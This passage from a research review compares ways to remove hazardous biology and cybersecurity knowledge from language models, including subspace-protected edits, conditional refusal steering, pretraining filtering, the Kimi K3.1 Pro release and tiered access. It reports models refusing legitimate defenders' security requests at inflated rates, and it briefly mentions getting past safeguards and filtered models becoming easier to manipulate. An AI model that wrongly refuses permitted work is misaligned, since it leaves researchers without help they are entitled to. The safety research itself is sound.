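Finding these directions requires benign requests that closely match harmful ones. Ronchetti took them from the dataset in *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026), which is built around 68 concepts with both harmful and benign uses, such as cybersecurity, encryption and chemical synthesis. For each of about 2,600 harmful requests, a language model wrote a benign request about the same concept, supervised by human annotators. Ronchetti used 2,076 of the benign requests to choose what to protect and set aside 519 pairs for testing.

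The method runs the benign questions through the model and records the activations that enter a given weight matrix W. It then looks for perpendicular directions p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, starting with the one along which these activations are largest overall. It stops once the directions account for 95% of the activations' total squared length, which Ronchetti calls their variation. All weighted sums of these directions form the protected subspace. Any activation h has an unprotected remainder:

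r = h − (p₁ · h)p₁ − (p₂ · h)p₂ − …

The edit adds a second matrix D that receives only this remainder:

new output = W h + D r

If the activation for a benign question lies entirely within the protected subspace, r is zero and the output stays the same, whatever D is. Real benign activations lie slightly outside the subspace, so the edit can still change their outputs a little. After training, the developer can merge D into W, so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

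In the judo example, m would be the only protected direction, and the violent passage's remainder would be (3.2, −2.4). Ablation can only delete that remainder, but a trained matrix D can use it to change the output in any way that helps, including a large shift towards a refusal. The edit can therefore suppress more than the c² rule suggests, provided the harmful text has a nonzero remainder.

Ronchetti checked whether protecting so many directions would leave room for the edit. With 100 benign questions, 95% of the variation took up only about 8% of the dimensions in the last quarter of the layers, where the edit was to go. But the share grows with the number of questions. In a separate measurement between layers, it rose from 4% with 10 questions to 16% with 100 and 27% with 500. The edit drew on 2,076 questions, so it probably protected more than 8% of the dimensions.

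The 95% threshold also takes account of a signal's size but not its usefulness. Common words account for some of the variation. A specialist fact about securing firmware might appear in only a few questions and fall within the 5% that the method leaves open to editing.

### What the protected edit achieved

Ronchetti trained D to make four small models (3 to 4 billion weights) worse at predicting hazardous cybersecurity text. The table gives percentages before and after the edit. The first two columns show the share of the 519 harmful questions and of their benign partners that each model answered instead of refusing.

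| Model | Harmful questions answered | Benign questions answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 100 → 100 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 100 → 100 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 100 → 100 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 99.6 → 99.8 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

Qwen refused most of the harmful questions it used to answer, without refusing any of the benign ones. Gemma improved much less, and SmolLM3 didn't improve at all.

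Ronchetti suggests that the outcome depends on whether a model already tends to refuse. The training used no examples of refusals, but in a model that sometimes refuses harmful questions, making the technical answer less likely makes a refusal relatively more likely. SmolLM3 almost never refused before the training. On this account, the edit mainly changes a model's willingness to answer. The WMDP scores support that, since Qwen lost barely one point on the multiple-choice questions and so still recognised nearly as many correct answers as before.

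The benign column counts any attempt at an answer, right or wrong, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. After the edit, Granite scored 32.3% on MMLU, not far above chance, but it still attempted 99.8% of the benign questions. In a comparison on Qwen, the same edit without the protected subspace also caused no loss on this measure. The measure therefore can't show how much benign knowledge the protection saved.

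Granite also shows the trade-off from the judo example in a real model. When Ronchetti raised the threshold from 95% to 99% of the benign variation, Granite's MMLU score after the edit rose from 32.3% to 43.3%, but its hazardous cybersecurity score also rose, from 28.1% to 33.3%.

A second version of the method calculates the edit directly, without training. It finds the main directions of hazardous text and removes them from W, except for any part that lies in the protected subspace. This lowered Gemma's WMDP score by two points, but the share of harmful questions that Gemma answered rose from 30.6% to 40.9%. Removing the hazardous directions may also have weakened Gemma's ability to recognise questions it should refuse.

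How well either version protects benign knowledge depends on the questions chosen. ConceptGuard covers moderately serious harms such as fraud and disinformation, but not inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism. A developer who wanted to protect knowledge of vaccine research would need thousands of questions from that field. Ronchetti didn't compare the method with RMU or other established unlearning methods, so it is also unclear how much it improves on them.

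### Removing what facts have in common

Matched questions take a lot of work to write, and the hazardous texts themselves may contain enough information to make them unnecessary. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) start from a harmless example. When they made a small Llama model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, the same change to the weights acted 84% as strongly on the fact that the capital of Spain is Madrid.

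A model can become less likely to output "Paris" in many ways. It can lose the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the meaning of "capital", or the pattern that an answer should follow the word "is". Ordinary training makes all of these changes together.

An invented example shows why. Let the first number in an activation stand for everything that sentences about capitals share, the second for France and the third for Spain:

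France: (10, 1, 0)

Spain: (10, 0, 1)

When a model trains on one text, the change in a weight matrix affects another text in proportion to the dot product of their activations. The French text's activation has a dot product of 101 with itself and 100 with the Spanish text's activation, so the change affects the Spanish text about 99% as strongly as the French one. If the developer first removes the shared part from the French activation, leaving (0, 1, 0), the dot product is 1 with the original French activation and 0 with the Spanish one. The developer then has to make a larger change to get the same effect on the French text, but that change no longer affects the Spanish text.

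Sondej and Yang apply this to both ingredients of a weight update, the activation entering a feed-forward layer and the error signal that training sends back to it. They remove the average from each, then the directions along which the texts vary most, 24 for activations and 36 for error signals, and calculate the update from what is left. The model's activations stay intact while it runs, so it can still use the shared knowledge.

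The method assumes that whatever many texts have in common is irrelevant to the fact being unlearned. This is plausible for a set of separate facts about pathogens, because what they share is mostly general biology and grammar. The method would work badly if the harmful element were what the texts had in common. Sondej and Yang give the example of tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may appear throughout the training texts.

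Sondej and Yang tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. For each question, they generated three short sentences stating the fact to be unlearned. They stopped unlearning as soon as the model's prediction error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Two older methods achieved almost nothing within that limit, so they allowed those methods 3%. They then trained every model further on different facts from the same field to see whether the unlearned facts came back.

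After this further training, the new method's reduction in accuracy was about 80 times as large as the best older method's for biology, and about 30 times as large for cybersecurity. These ratios are high partly because the older methods achieved so little. If an older method lowers accuracy by half a point, a reduction 80 times as large is 40 points. The result is still impressive because the new method did much less general damage.

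It also gives developers a practical reason to avoid damaging benign knowledge. Across 50 runs, the unlearning that happened before general error had risen by 0.1% survived further training, but most of the later unlearning could be reversed. Sondej and Yang think that damaging shared knowledge lowers the test score without removing the targeted fact. They think any later training on related text repairs the shared knowledge and makes the fact usable again. If they are right, sparing benign knowledge and removing hazardous knowledge conflict less than the judo arithmetic suggests.

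However, a small rise in error on Wikipedia could hide serious damage to virology, just as an average MMLU score can. The experiment also removed a few hundred facts at most, and covering all of hazardous biology would take orders of magnitude more. Sondej and Yang note that existing forget sets consist mostly of benign text, and in their experience, cutting unnecessary words from the forget texts greatly reduced the damage. But to produce such texts, somebody would have to write down the dangerous facts in concentrated form, which creates its own security risk.

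### Steering only when the input calls for it

The methods described so far apply the same change to every text and try to make it harmless where it isn't needed. A conditional method first checks whether the text needs steering.

In the judo example, a developer could use the cosine between a text's activation and v as the check. The cosine is 0.6 for the judo lesson and 1 for the violent passage, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. The developer can then ablate the uncorrected v from the violent passage alone, which removes all the violence and leaves the judo lesson's reading unchanged. This avoids the c² trade-off as long as the check classifies texts correctly.

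Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built such a check with two vectors. One is a condition vector c, fitted to the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the other is a refusal vector v:

h' = h + g a v

Here g is 1 if the activation is similar enough to c, and 0 otherwise. The check can happen in an early layer and the addition of the refusal vector in later ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, the refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful requests, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Two other models gave similar results. Without the condition, the same refusal vector made models refuse harmless requests too.

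The harmless requests were general, such as naming two countries that use the euro. A check that can tell those from requests for help with a crime may still fail on a judo coach's harmless question. Lee and colleagues found a sign of this when they restricted a model to answering one category of request and refusing all others. The restriction worked better for hate speech, which differs a lot in meaning from the other categories, than for legal opinions. Questions about vaccines and pathogens are even closer in meaning, so a check may have more trouble separating them.

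Muhamed and colleagues' method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, uses sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to check whether to intervene on an input. It selects features that fire much more strongly on hazardous text than on Wikipedia, then measures the share of the input's tokens on which at least one of them fires. If the share is above a threshold, the method sets all the selected features to a large negative value throughout the input; otherwise it changes nothing. A single mention of infection in a history essay would probably not trigger this method, although it would have triggered the earlier method of Farrell and colleagues.

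Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the hazardous biology questions it had originally got right then fell to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% after RMU. The model kept 99.3% of its correct answers on unrelated subjects. With the same features but without the check, stronger settings lowered its scores on those subjects.

The unrelated subjects didn't include biology, so the reported scores wouldn't drop if the method impaired the model's knowledge of it. The choice of threshold suggests that it might. Muhamed and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of Wikipedia passages fell below it, which means the method acts on the other 5%. In the masking experiment, biology made up about 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, so the 5% could include nearly every passage on biology.

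A separate test was harder because the texts to forget and to keep were alike. Muhamed and colleagues taught a model BBC news articles and then suppressed its knowledge of some of them. Its score on those articles fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while its score on the others fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. The method can evidently separate similar texts that contain different facts. This is encouraging, but separating knowledge of vaccines from knowledge of bioweapons may be harder, because both may depend on the same fact.

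Sheng and colleagues make the decision less abrupt by combining a condition with a protected subspace. They calculate the remainder r from benign requests, as Ronchetti does, and fit a matrix that turns the remainder of a harmful request into a refusal vector. For a typical benign request the remainder is close to zero, so the steering nearly vanishes without any threshold. They report more refusals of harmful requests than with earlier steering methods, with general abilities largely intact. *GAPS* (2026) changes a number in the activation only if its present value is more typical of the unwanted concept than of the wanted one.

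### Identical questions with different purposes

All of these conditions depend on the activation, which depends only on the text and the weights. If two people send a model the same text, it computes the same activations for both, so any such check gives the same result.

Many sensitive questions are also routine. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so might somebody who wants to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect. If a check blocks the question, the vaccine designer can't get the answer either, but if it lets the question through, both can.

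A user can explain the purpose of a question, which changes the text and therefore the activations. But Wybitul points out that people can invent such explanations. A check that relies on them will let through anyone who lies well, while a check that ignores them can only judge the question itself.

A protected subspace has the same limit. If a harmful question and a benign one are worded identically, their activations are also identical, so protecting one completely protects the other. This is the c² rule with a cosine of 1. Better contrast sets and larger dictionaries can't help, because the text contains no difference. Conditional steering can therefore be useful against requests whose wording reveals their purpose, but it can't separate harmful requests from benign ones when the wording is the same.

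### When training finds another route

Blocking a direction raises a different problem if the model is still learning, because the model may learn to get around the block. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a model that trains on mathematics problems written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. A developer might try to prevent this by identifying the pirate directions and removing them from every training update. According to Goodfire, this fails because training still rewards pirate speech, and the model eventually finds another way to represent it.

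The same could happen to a developer who keeps training a model on virology papers while blocking a direction for hazardous knowledge. Predicting those papers well requires some of that knowledge, so training would tend to store it elsewhere. The developer would not detect this by measuring along the blocked direction.

The objection doesn't apply in the same way to steering a finished model, because its weights no longer change and it can't learn a new route. It may already have one through ordinary redundancy, since other neurons or features can carry the same information. The objection becomes relevant again if a customer later trains the model on new text.

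Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning and Collapse of Irrelevant Representations are intermediate cases. Both train the weights to make the model worse at hazardous text, but they block certain directions to protect the benign knowledge that lies along them. If training got around the block, it would therefore damage benign knowledge rather than preserve hazardous knowledge. One speculative explanation for Granite's large loss on MMLU is that training made the model worse at hazardous text through dimensions that general knowledge also uses but the benign questions didn't cover. Sondej and Yang found that the common directions drift as the weights change, and they recalculate those directions after every pass through the forget texts.

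Goodfire recommends not working against the training process. It lists preventative steering among its inspirations, along with gradient routing, which the masking experiment was based on. Neither method blocks what training on the text reinforces.

### What refinement steering would need

None of these methods has yet been shown to do everything a developer would want. A convincing test needs matched benign questions and answers graded for accuracy. Kale and Harris came closer to this with ConceptGuard. They taught models both harmful and benign answers, applied four unlearning methods, and had another model score the resulting answers. Their separation score is the average helpfulness of answers to the benign questions minus the average harmfulness of answers to the harmful ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best method, RMU, reached 0.31. A model that had learned only the benign answers reached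 0.62, so a higher score was possible.

Even training the model to refuse the harmful requests gave better separation (0.43) than any unlearning method. Refusal training had the advantage of extra examples, and it leaves the knowledge in place, but a more complicated method ought to beat it.

The results also varied by subject, so a developer can't rely on an average. In Llama, all four methods did well on encryption and badly on automation, and chemical synthesis was among the three worst subjects for two of them. In the smaller Qwen model, however, automation was among the three best subjects for three methods, so a test on one subject or model is weak evidence about another.

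The edit also needs a protected subspace, and the developer has to hope that it covers more than the questions used to build it. Sondej and Yang found some evidence that it can. They used the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy to identify which parts of an update would harm similar facts, then removed those parts while unlearning the fact about Paris. Removing whole rows and columns of the update cut the damage to a similar fact about Spain from 33% to 5% of the effect on a reworded version of the Paris fact. It is unknown whether a few thousand questions can protect the whole of virology in the same way.

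Steering only when a check is triggered limits the damage further, but the check's threshold involves a compromise. In the experiments by Muhamed and colleagues, a threshold above the 95th percentile of Wikipedia text let more hazardous questions through, and one below the 90th harmed more general knowledge. The damage to a subject is roughly the share of its questions that trigger the steering, multiplied by the damage each time. For example, if a check misfired on 1% of all questions but 40% of those about vaccines, and steering ruined every answer it touched, the average user would hardly notice, but a vaccine researcher would lose two answers in five. Developers therefore have to measure misfires on the benign subjects closest to the hazardous one.

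The strength of an edit needs to be tuned separately for each model. Ronchetti used the same training settings on all four models, and the results ranged from a large drop in harmful answers to a collapse in general knowledge. Forecasts of side effects can help researchers decide where to look for damage as the strength rises. Sondej and Yang's limit of 0.1% is also a useful example, because it stops the edit when damage begins instead of when the hazardous score looks low enough.

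Finally, the developer has to check that the target knowledge is gone, since a model can score low while the knowledge remains in its weights. The check should cover the version that people will use. Companies often compress a model before release by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that existing unlearning methods typically changed each weight by far less than the gap between those values, so rounding undid much of the change. Where a method had clearly lowered a model's score on hazardous biology, rounding raised the score again by several percentage points.

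Sadhu and colleagues also propose a check on the model's internals. They estimate how much each connection s contributes to the hazardous answers, before and after unlearning, and calculate

(total change in the contributions) / (total of the original contributions)

A value near zero means the mechanism that produced the answers is still intact, even if the model now refuses every question. A value near 1 or above suggests that it has changed substantially.

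This test would catch a model that has only learned to refuse, but a high value doesn't prove that the edit was precise. When Sadhu and colleagues aimed their method at the parts they had identified as responsible for the knowledge, the value was 1.14. When they aimed it at randomly chosen parts of the same size, the hazardous score fell by about the same amount and the value was still 0.74. They also measure how much the rest of the model has changed, because an edit that damaged the whole model would score well on this test too.

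## Leaving material out of training, or keeping it and restricting access

Instead of editing a model's knowledge, a developer can remove hazardous text before training, or train on everything and restrict who may use the model. Removing the text also deprives every user of the benign knowledge in it. Restricting access keeps that knowledge in the model, but some people with a good reason to ask won't get an answer.

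### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text with hazardous biology removed. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained a larger share of instructional and specialised material.

They filtered in two stages, because checking every document carefully would have taken too much compute. The first stage searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out from the biomedical papers in WMDP's forget set. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain hazardous knowledge. Together, the two stages added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

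The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms on the keyword list, which was 8.4% of the main training text. Much of this was probably harmless, since the list includes terms that any immunology student would use, such as "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells". In a test on labelled documents, the keyword search caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A much looser filter removed only documents that the classifier rated more likely hazardous than not, which were 0.9% of the main training text. By the classifier's estimate, about eight in nine of the documents that the strictest filter removed were probably harmless.

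O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the wording of each answer, much as Shone and Dunlap did with unlearned models. The table gives percentages, and guessing would score about 25% on the first three tests.

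| Filter | Hazardous biology, picking a letter | Hazardous biology, right wording ranked first | MMLU | Average of MMLU and three other general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, plus the classifier in the last stage of training | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

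Unlike many of the unlearned models, the filtered models ranked the wordings at about chance and did somewhat better with letters, perhaps because seeing all the options together helps a model guess. This is good evidence that the filtered models never learned most of the material.

Filtering seems to have removed little general knowledge, although the scores are too noisy to detect a small loss. Most of the apparent gain in the third row comes from a seven-point rise on one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. If that score can move so far for no obvious reason, the 1.7-point fall on MMLU may also be due to chance. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology separately as examples of benign knowledge, but they left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap so much with WMDP, so the results reveal little about what the filtered models still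 know in those two fields.

Filtering was also much harder to undo than methods applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon made circuit breaking ineffective but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge. The filtered models also resisted further training on 300 million tokens of closely related scientific text.

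A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, which is the main limit of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because filtering had not affected their ability to read. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model. But someone who can find a paper may not understand it, and language models are especially good at explaining difficult text.

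Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at answering from the abstract. This reduces the risk, but it would presumably also stop the model from summarising a virology paper for a vaccine researcher. O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing false biology into the training text, which often raised the models' scores on hazardous knowledge. They suspect that the biological vocabulary alone made the models better at guessing.

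### Anthropic's filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Their work covers chemistry, which Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn. They used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

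At the chosen threshold, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, this removed a third of the unfiltered model's above-chance score:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The filtered model did not score significantly lower on general knowledge, code, prose, or harmless chemistry and biology. However, the unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge that the experiment provides little evidence about models with a lot of it. Stricter filtering thresholds mainly reduced performance on harmless chemistry and biology, where one would expect the most overlap with hazardous material.

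A more accurate classifier did not produce a better filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written instructions, was the most accurate at sorting artificial examples into harmful and harmless. But when Chen and colleagues used it to double-check the documents a smaller classifier had flagged, the filtered model's hazardous score rose slightly. They think real training documents may differ too much from the artificial ones. So finding out whether a filter works requires training a model on the filtered text, which is expensive.

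Companies already use such filters. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for a model whose weights it released. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are very secretive about how they prepare their training data.

### When the labels are wrong

Every filter misses some hazardous text. A classifier may overlook a few paragraphs of virology in a history of an epidemic, and the model learns from them as it would from any other text. Selective gradient masking, the method Wybitul and colleagues used to vary entanglement, is less affected by such mistakes. Shilov and colleagues designed it to remove knowledge by deleting the reserved weights after training, and those weights also absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled hazardous text.

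In one run of their experiment with English and Spanish stories, they left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

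The leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Filtering may instead get harder with scale. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately planted documents, which found that the number needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. If documents that a filter misses work the same way, a larger dataset needs a more accurate filter, because the same error rate lets more of them through.

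In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. In medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences, it did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. It could learn chemistry from a chemistry article while most of the biology in that article went into the weights to be deleted.

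Masking takes more computing than filtering. The masked model's general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computing. On a $1 billion training run, that would waste about $50 million. Both filtered models had slightly better general knowledge than the unfiltered one, because the training time saved on biology went to other subjects.

Masking was about as durable as filtering. The masked and strictly filtered models both needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to catch up with an ordinary model, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. But these models were tiny by commercial standards, so the results don't show whether masking would keep a large model from answering hazardous questions.

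### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried removing cyberattack material from the training of a very large model. It launched the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. It traced the skill to security material scattered through the general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the public release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

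It then tested the model's hacking skill in-house. For each task, the model received the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and had to produce a working attack in a controlled environment. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

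So the released model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that the unfiltered version had gained over K3, or about five sixths. The drop looks larger if one counts failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Scores near the top of a test also hide differences in skill. The models had three attempts at each task. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the score would be

1 − (1 − p)³

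and p would be about 54% for the unfiltered version, 43% for the released one and 13% for K3. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these are only rough figures, but on any of these measures the released model is far closer to the unfiltered version than to K3.

The model may have rebuilt the skill from ordinary programming. Exploiting a flaw, like fixing a bug, requires reading unfamiliar code, working out how data moves through it, and trying things until something works. The flaws were also recent, so the model had to work out most of each attack itself and could rely less on remembering old ones. This fits the view that a dangerous capability consists mostly of ordinary skills.

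But the comparison can't show that this is what happened. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Moonshot may also have missed a lot of the security material, since ordinary software projects are full of discussions about security fixes. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to train a model of this size from scratch on text with almost no security material. The result also concerns a skill, so we can't infer from it how well a model could do without particular facts about pathogens.

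AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as not wanting its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest aim than making the model harmless. On the in-house test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%, below the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro but above the released one, so an attacker who cared only about this kind of task would have gained nothing from the new release.

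In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had K3.1 Pro attack simulated corporate networks, which takes many steps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June under tight restrictions. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks. So although it was behind an open rival at writing single attacks, it advanced what open models could do in longer ones. A developer who wants to stay behind the frontier therefore needs to check several kinds of task.

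The removal probably hurt defenders too. Security teams write attacks on their own software to find out whether a flaw is serious and whether a fix works, so a model that is worse at writing attacks helps them less. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and the drop from 90.5% to 81.0% presumably affects defenders as well. The company's published coding scores don't show how much else the model lost. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on an in-house programming test, up from 55.95% for K3, but measuring the loss would require comparing it with the version that kept the security material.

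### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic restricted access with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

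Restricting access to approved users avoids entanglement, because Anthropic doesn't have to separate dangerous knowledge from benign knowledge inside the model. It also helps when people with different purposes ask identical questions. Every kind of conditional steering failed in that case, but approval adds information about who is asking. Wybitul recommends access controls for this reason in an essay on the subject.

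Restricting access burdens legitimate users without approval, because when harmful questions are rare, even an accurate safeguard mostly blocks harmless ones. Suppose a company receives a million biology questions, of which 100 are harmful, and its safeguard blocks 95% of the harmful questions and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 95 harmful questions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so over 99% of the blocked questions would be harmless.

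The error rate is probably well above average for scientists, because their questions contain the words that safeguards screen for. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that such words nearly tripled the rate at which models refused defenders' requests in cybersecurity competitions. The models themselves made those refusals, and separate safeguards could do better or worse. To judge the arrangement, one would want to know what share of ordinary requests from virologists and toxicologists Fable wrongly blocks.

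Requiring approval for access favours large laboratories over students and volunteers who maintain widely used programs alone. They may need the same knowledge but have no organisation to apply through. But a company that restricts access can correct its mistakes quickly. If a safeguard keeps blocking questions about vaccine storage, the company can adjust it that week, whereas a developer who filtered too much immunology out of the training data has to train the model again.

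Restricting access leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues expect safeguards that screen a model's inputs to stop most attacks, but not all. Anyone who gets past the safeguards, or who steals the weights or an approved user's account, can reach all of the model's knowledge. They would get much less from a filtered model.

A company could combine the two approaches. Shilov and colleagues point out that masking yields two models from one training run, one from before the reserved weights are deleted and one from after. Approved researchers could use the first, and the public could use the second, from which the dangerous knowledge has actually been removed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving approved users a filtered model together with a database of the missing material. The model's ability to use information it reads would then be an advantage. Under either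 arrangement, a student without approval would still lose the benign knowledge removed along with the dangerous knowledge.

### Can a model work out what it never read?

The main argument against removal is that a capable model can reconstruct the missing knowledge. Hazardous facts follow to some extent from general chemistry, biology and computing, which a model must know to be useful. A model that reasons better can derive more of them, so a filter that works on a weak model may do little to a strong one. By this argument, the developer permanently gives up some benign knowledge for protection that weakens as models improve.

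Defenders of removal reply that reconstruction still takes effort and goes wrong more often than remembering. Suppose a plan depends on five facts. A model that learned them in training recalls each one correctly 95% of the time, while a filtered model has to derive them and gets each one right 70% of the time. Their chances of getting all five right are

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 and 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

The person using the filtered model also cannot easily tell which of the five is wrong. Finding out may require equipment, materials and skill that an amateur lacks.

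The reply is much weaker if the model can check its own work. If it can test each fact immediately and gets three independent tries, its chance of getting each fact right rises to 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97, and its chance of getting all five right rises to about 0.87. That is higher than the chance for the model that remembered the facts but could not test them. In software, the model can see immediately whether an attack works on a test machine. In biology, checking a guess usually requires a laboratory experiment that may take weeks. Removal should therefore protect better against biological misuse than against hacking, and the small drop in K3.1 Pro's score is what one would expect if this is right.

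O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, and fails for general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. They cite two studies in which developers filtered out toxic text and sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. Hacking seems to fall between precise facts and general tendencies, because it draws on particular facts about software and on skills that every programmer practises.

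No one has directly tested the argument in biology yet. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained were too weak to reconstruct much, and even their unfiltered models scored below 45% on MMLU. K3.1 Pro is strong enough, but its developer removed security material, not biology. A fair test would filter biology from the training text of a model that reasons as well as K3.1 Pro, then measure how much longer it took to reach the same answers and how often it got them wrong.

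### When anyone can download the weights

Fable's safeguards work because Anthropic keeps the weights and runs the model itself. A company that publishes a model's weights can't approve users, watch for suspicious requests or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous, and anyone can remove the safeguards. A developer considering an open release therefore has to leave the dangerous knowledge out, accept the risk of leaving it in, or not publish the weights.

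A developer that doesn't publish a model's weights gives up some of the benefits of open models. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of safety research among these benefits. For example, a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company can run an open model on its own computers.

For open models, the durability of filtering matters more than its effect on the first test score. Restoring the missing knowledge takes good training text as well as computing power, and O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be harder to get. Even WMDP and its associated texts were expensive to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to collect. This hinders an individual much more than a government or a well-funded group.

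Open models also limit what restricting access to closed models can achieve. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and its tests of K3.1 Pro suggest that the gap has roughly held. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack in those tests cost about $42 to run. Anthropic could keep Mythos 5 away from most attackers, but about five months after its release they could download a model that did about as well. Unless the developers of open models leave more material out of training, restricting a closed model mainly gives defenders a few months to fix their software first.
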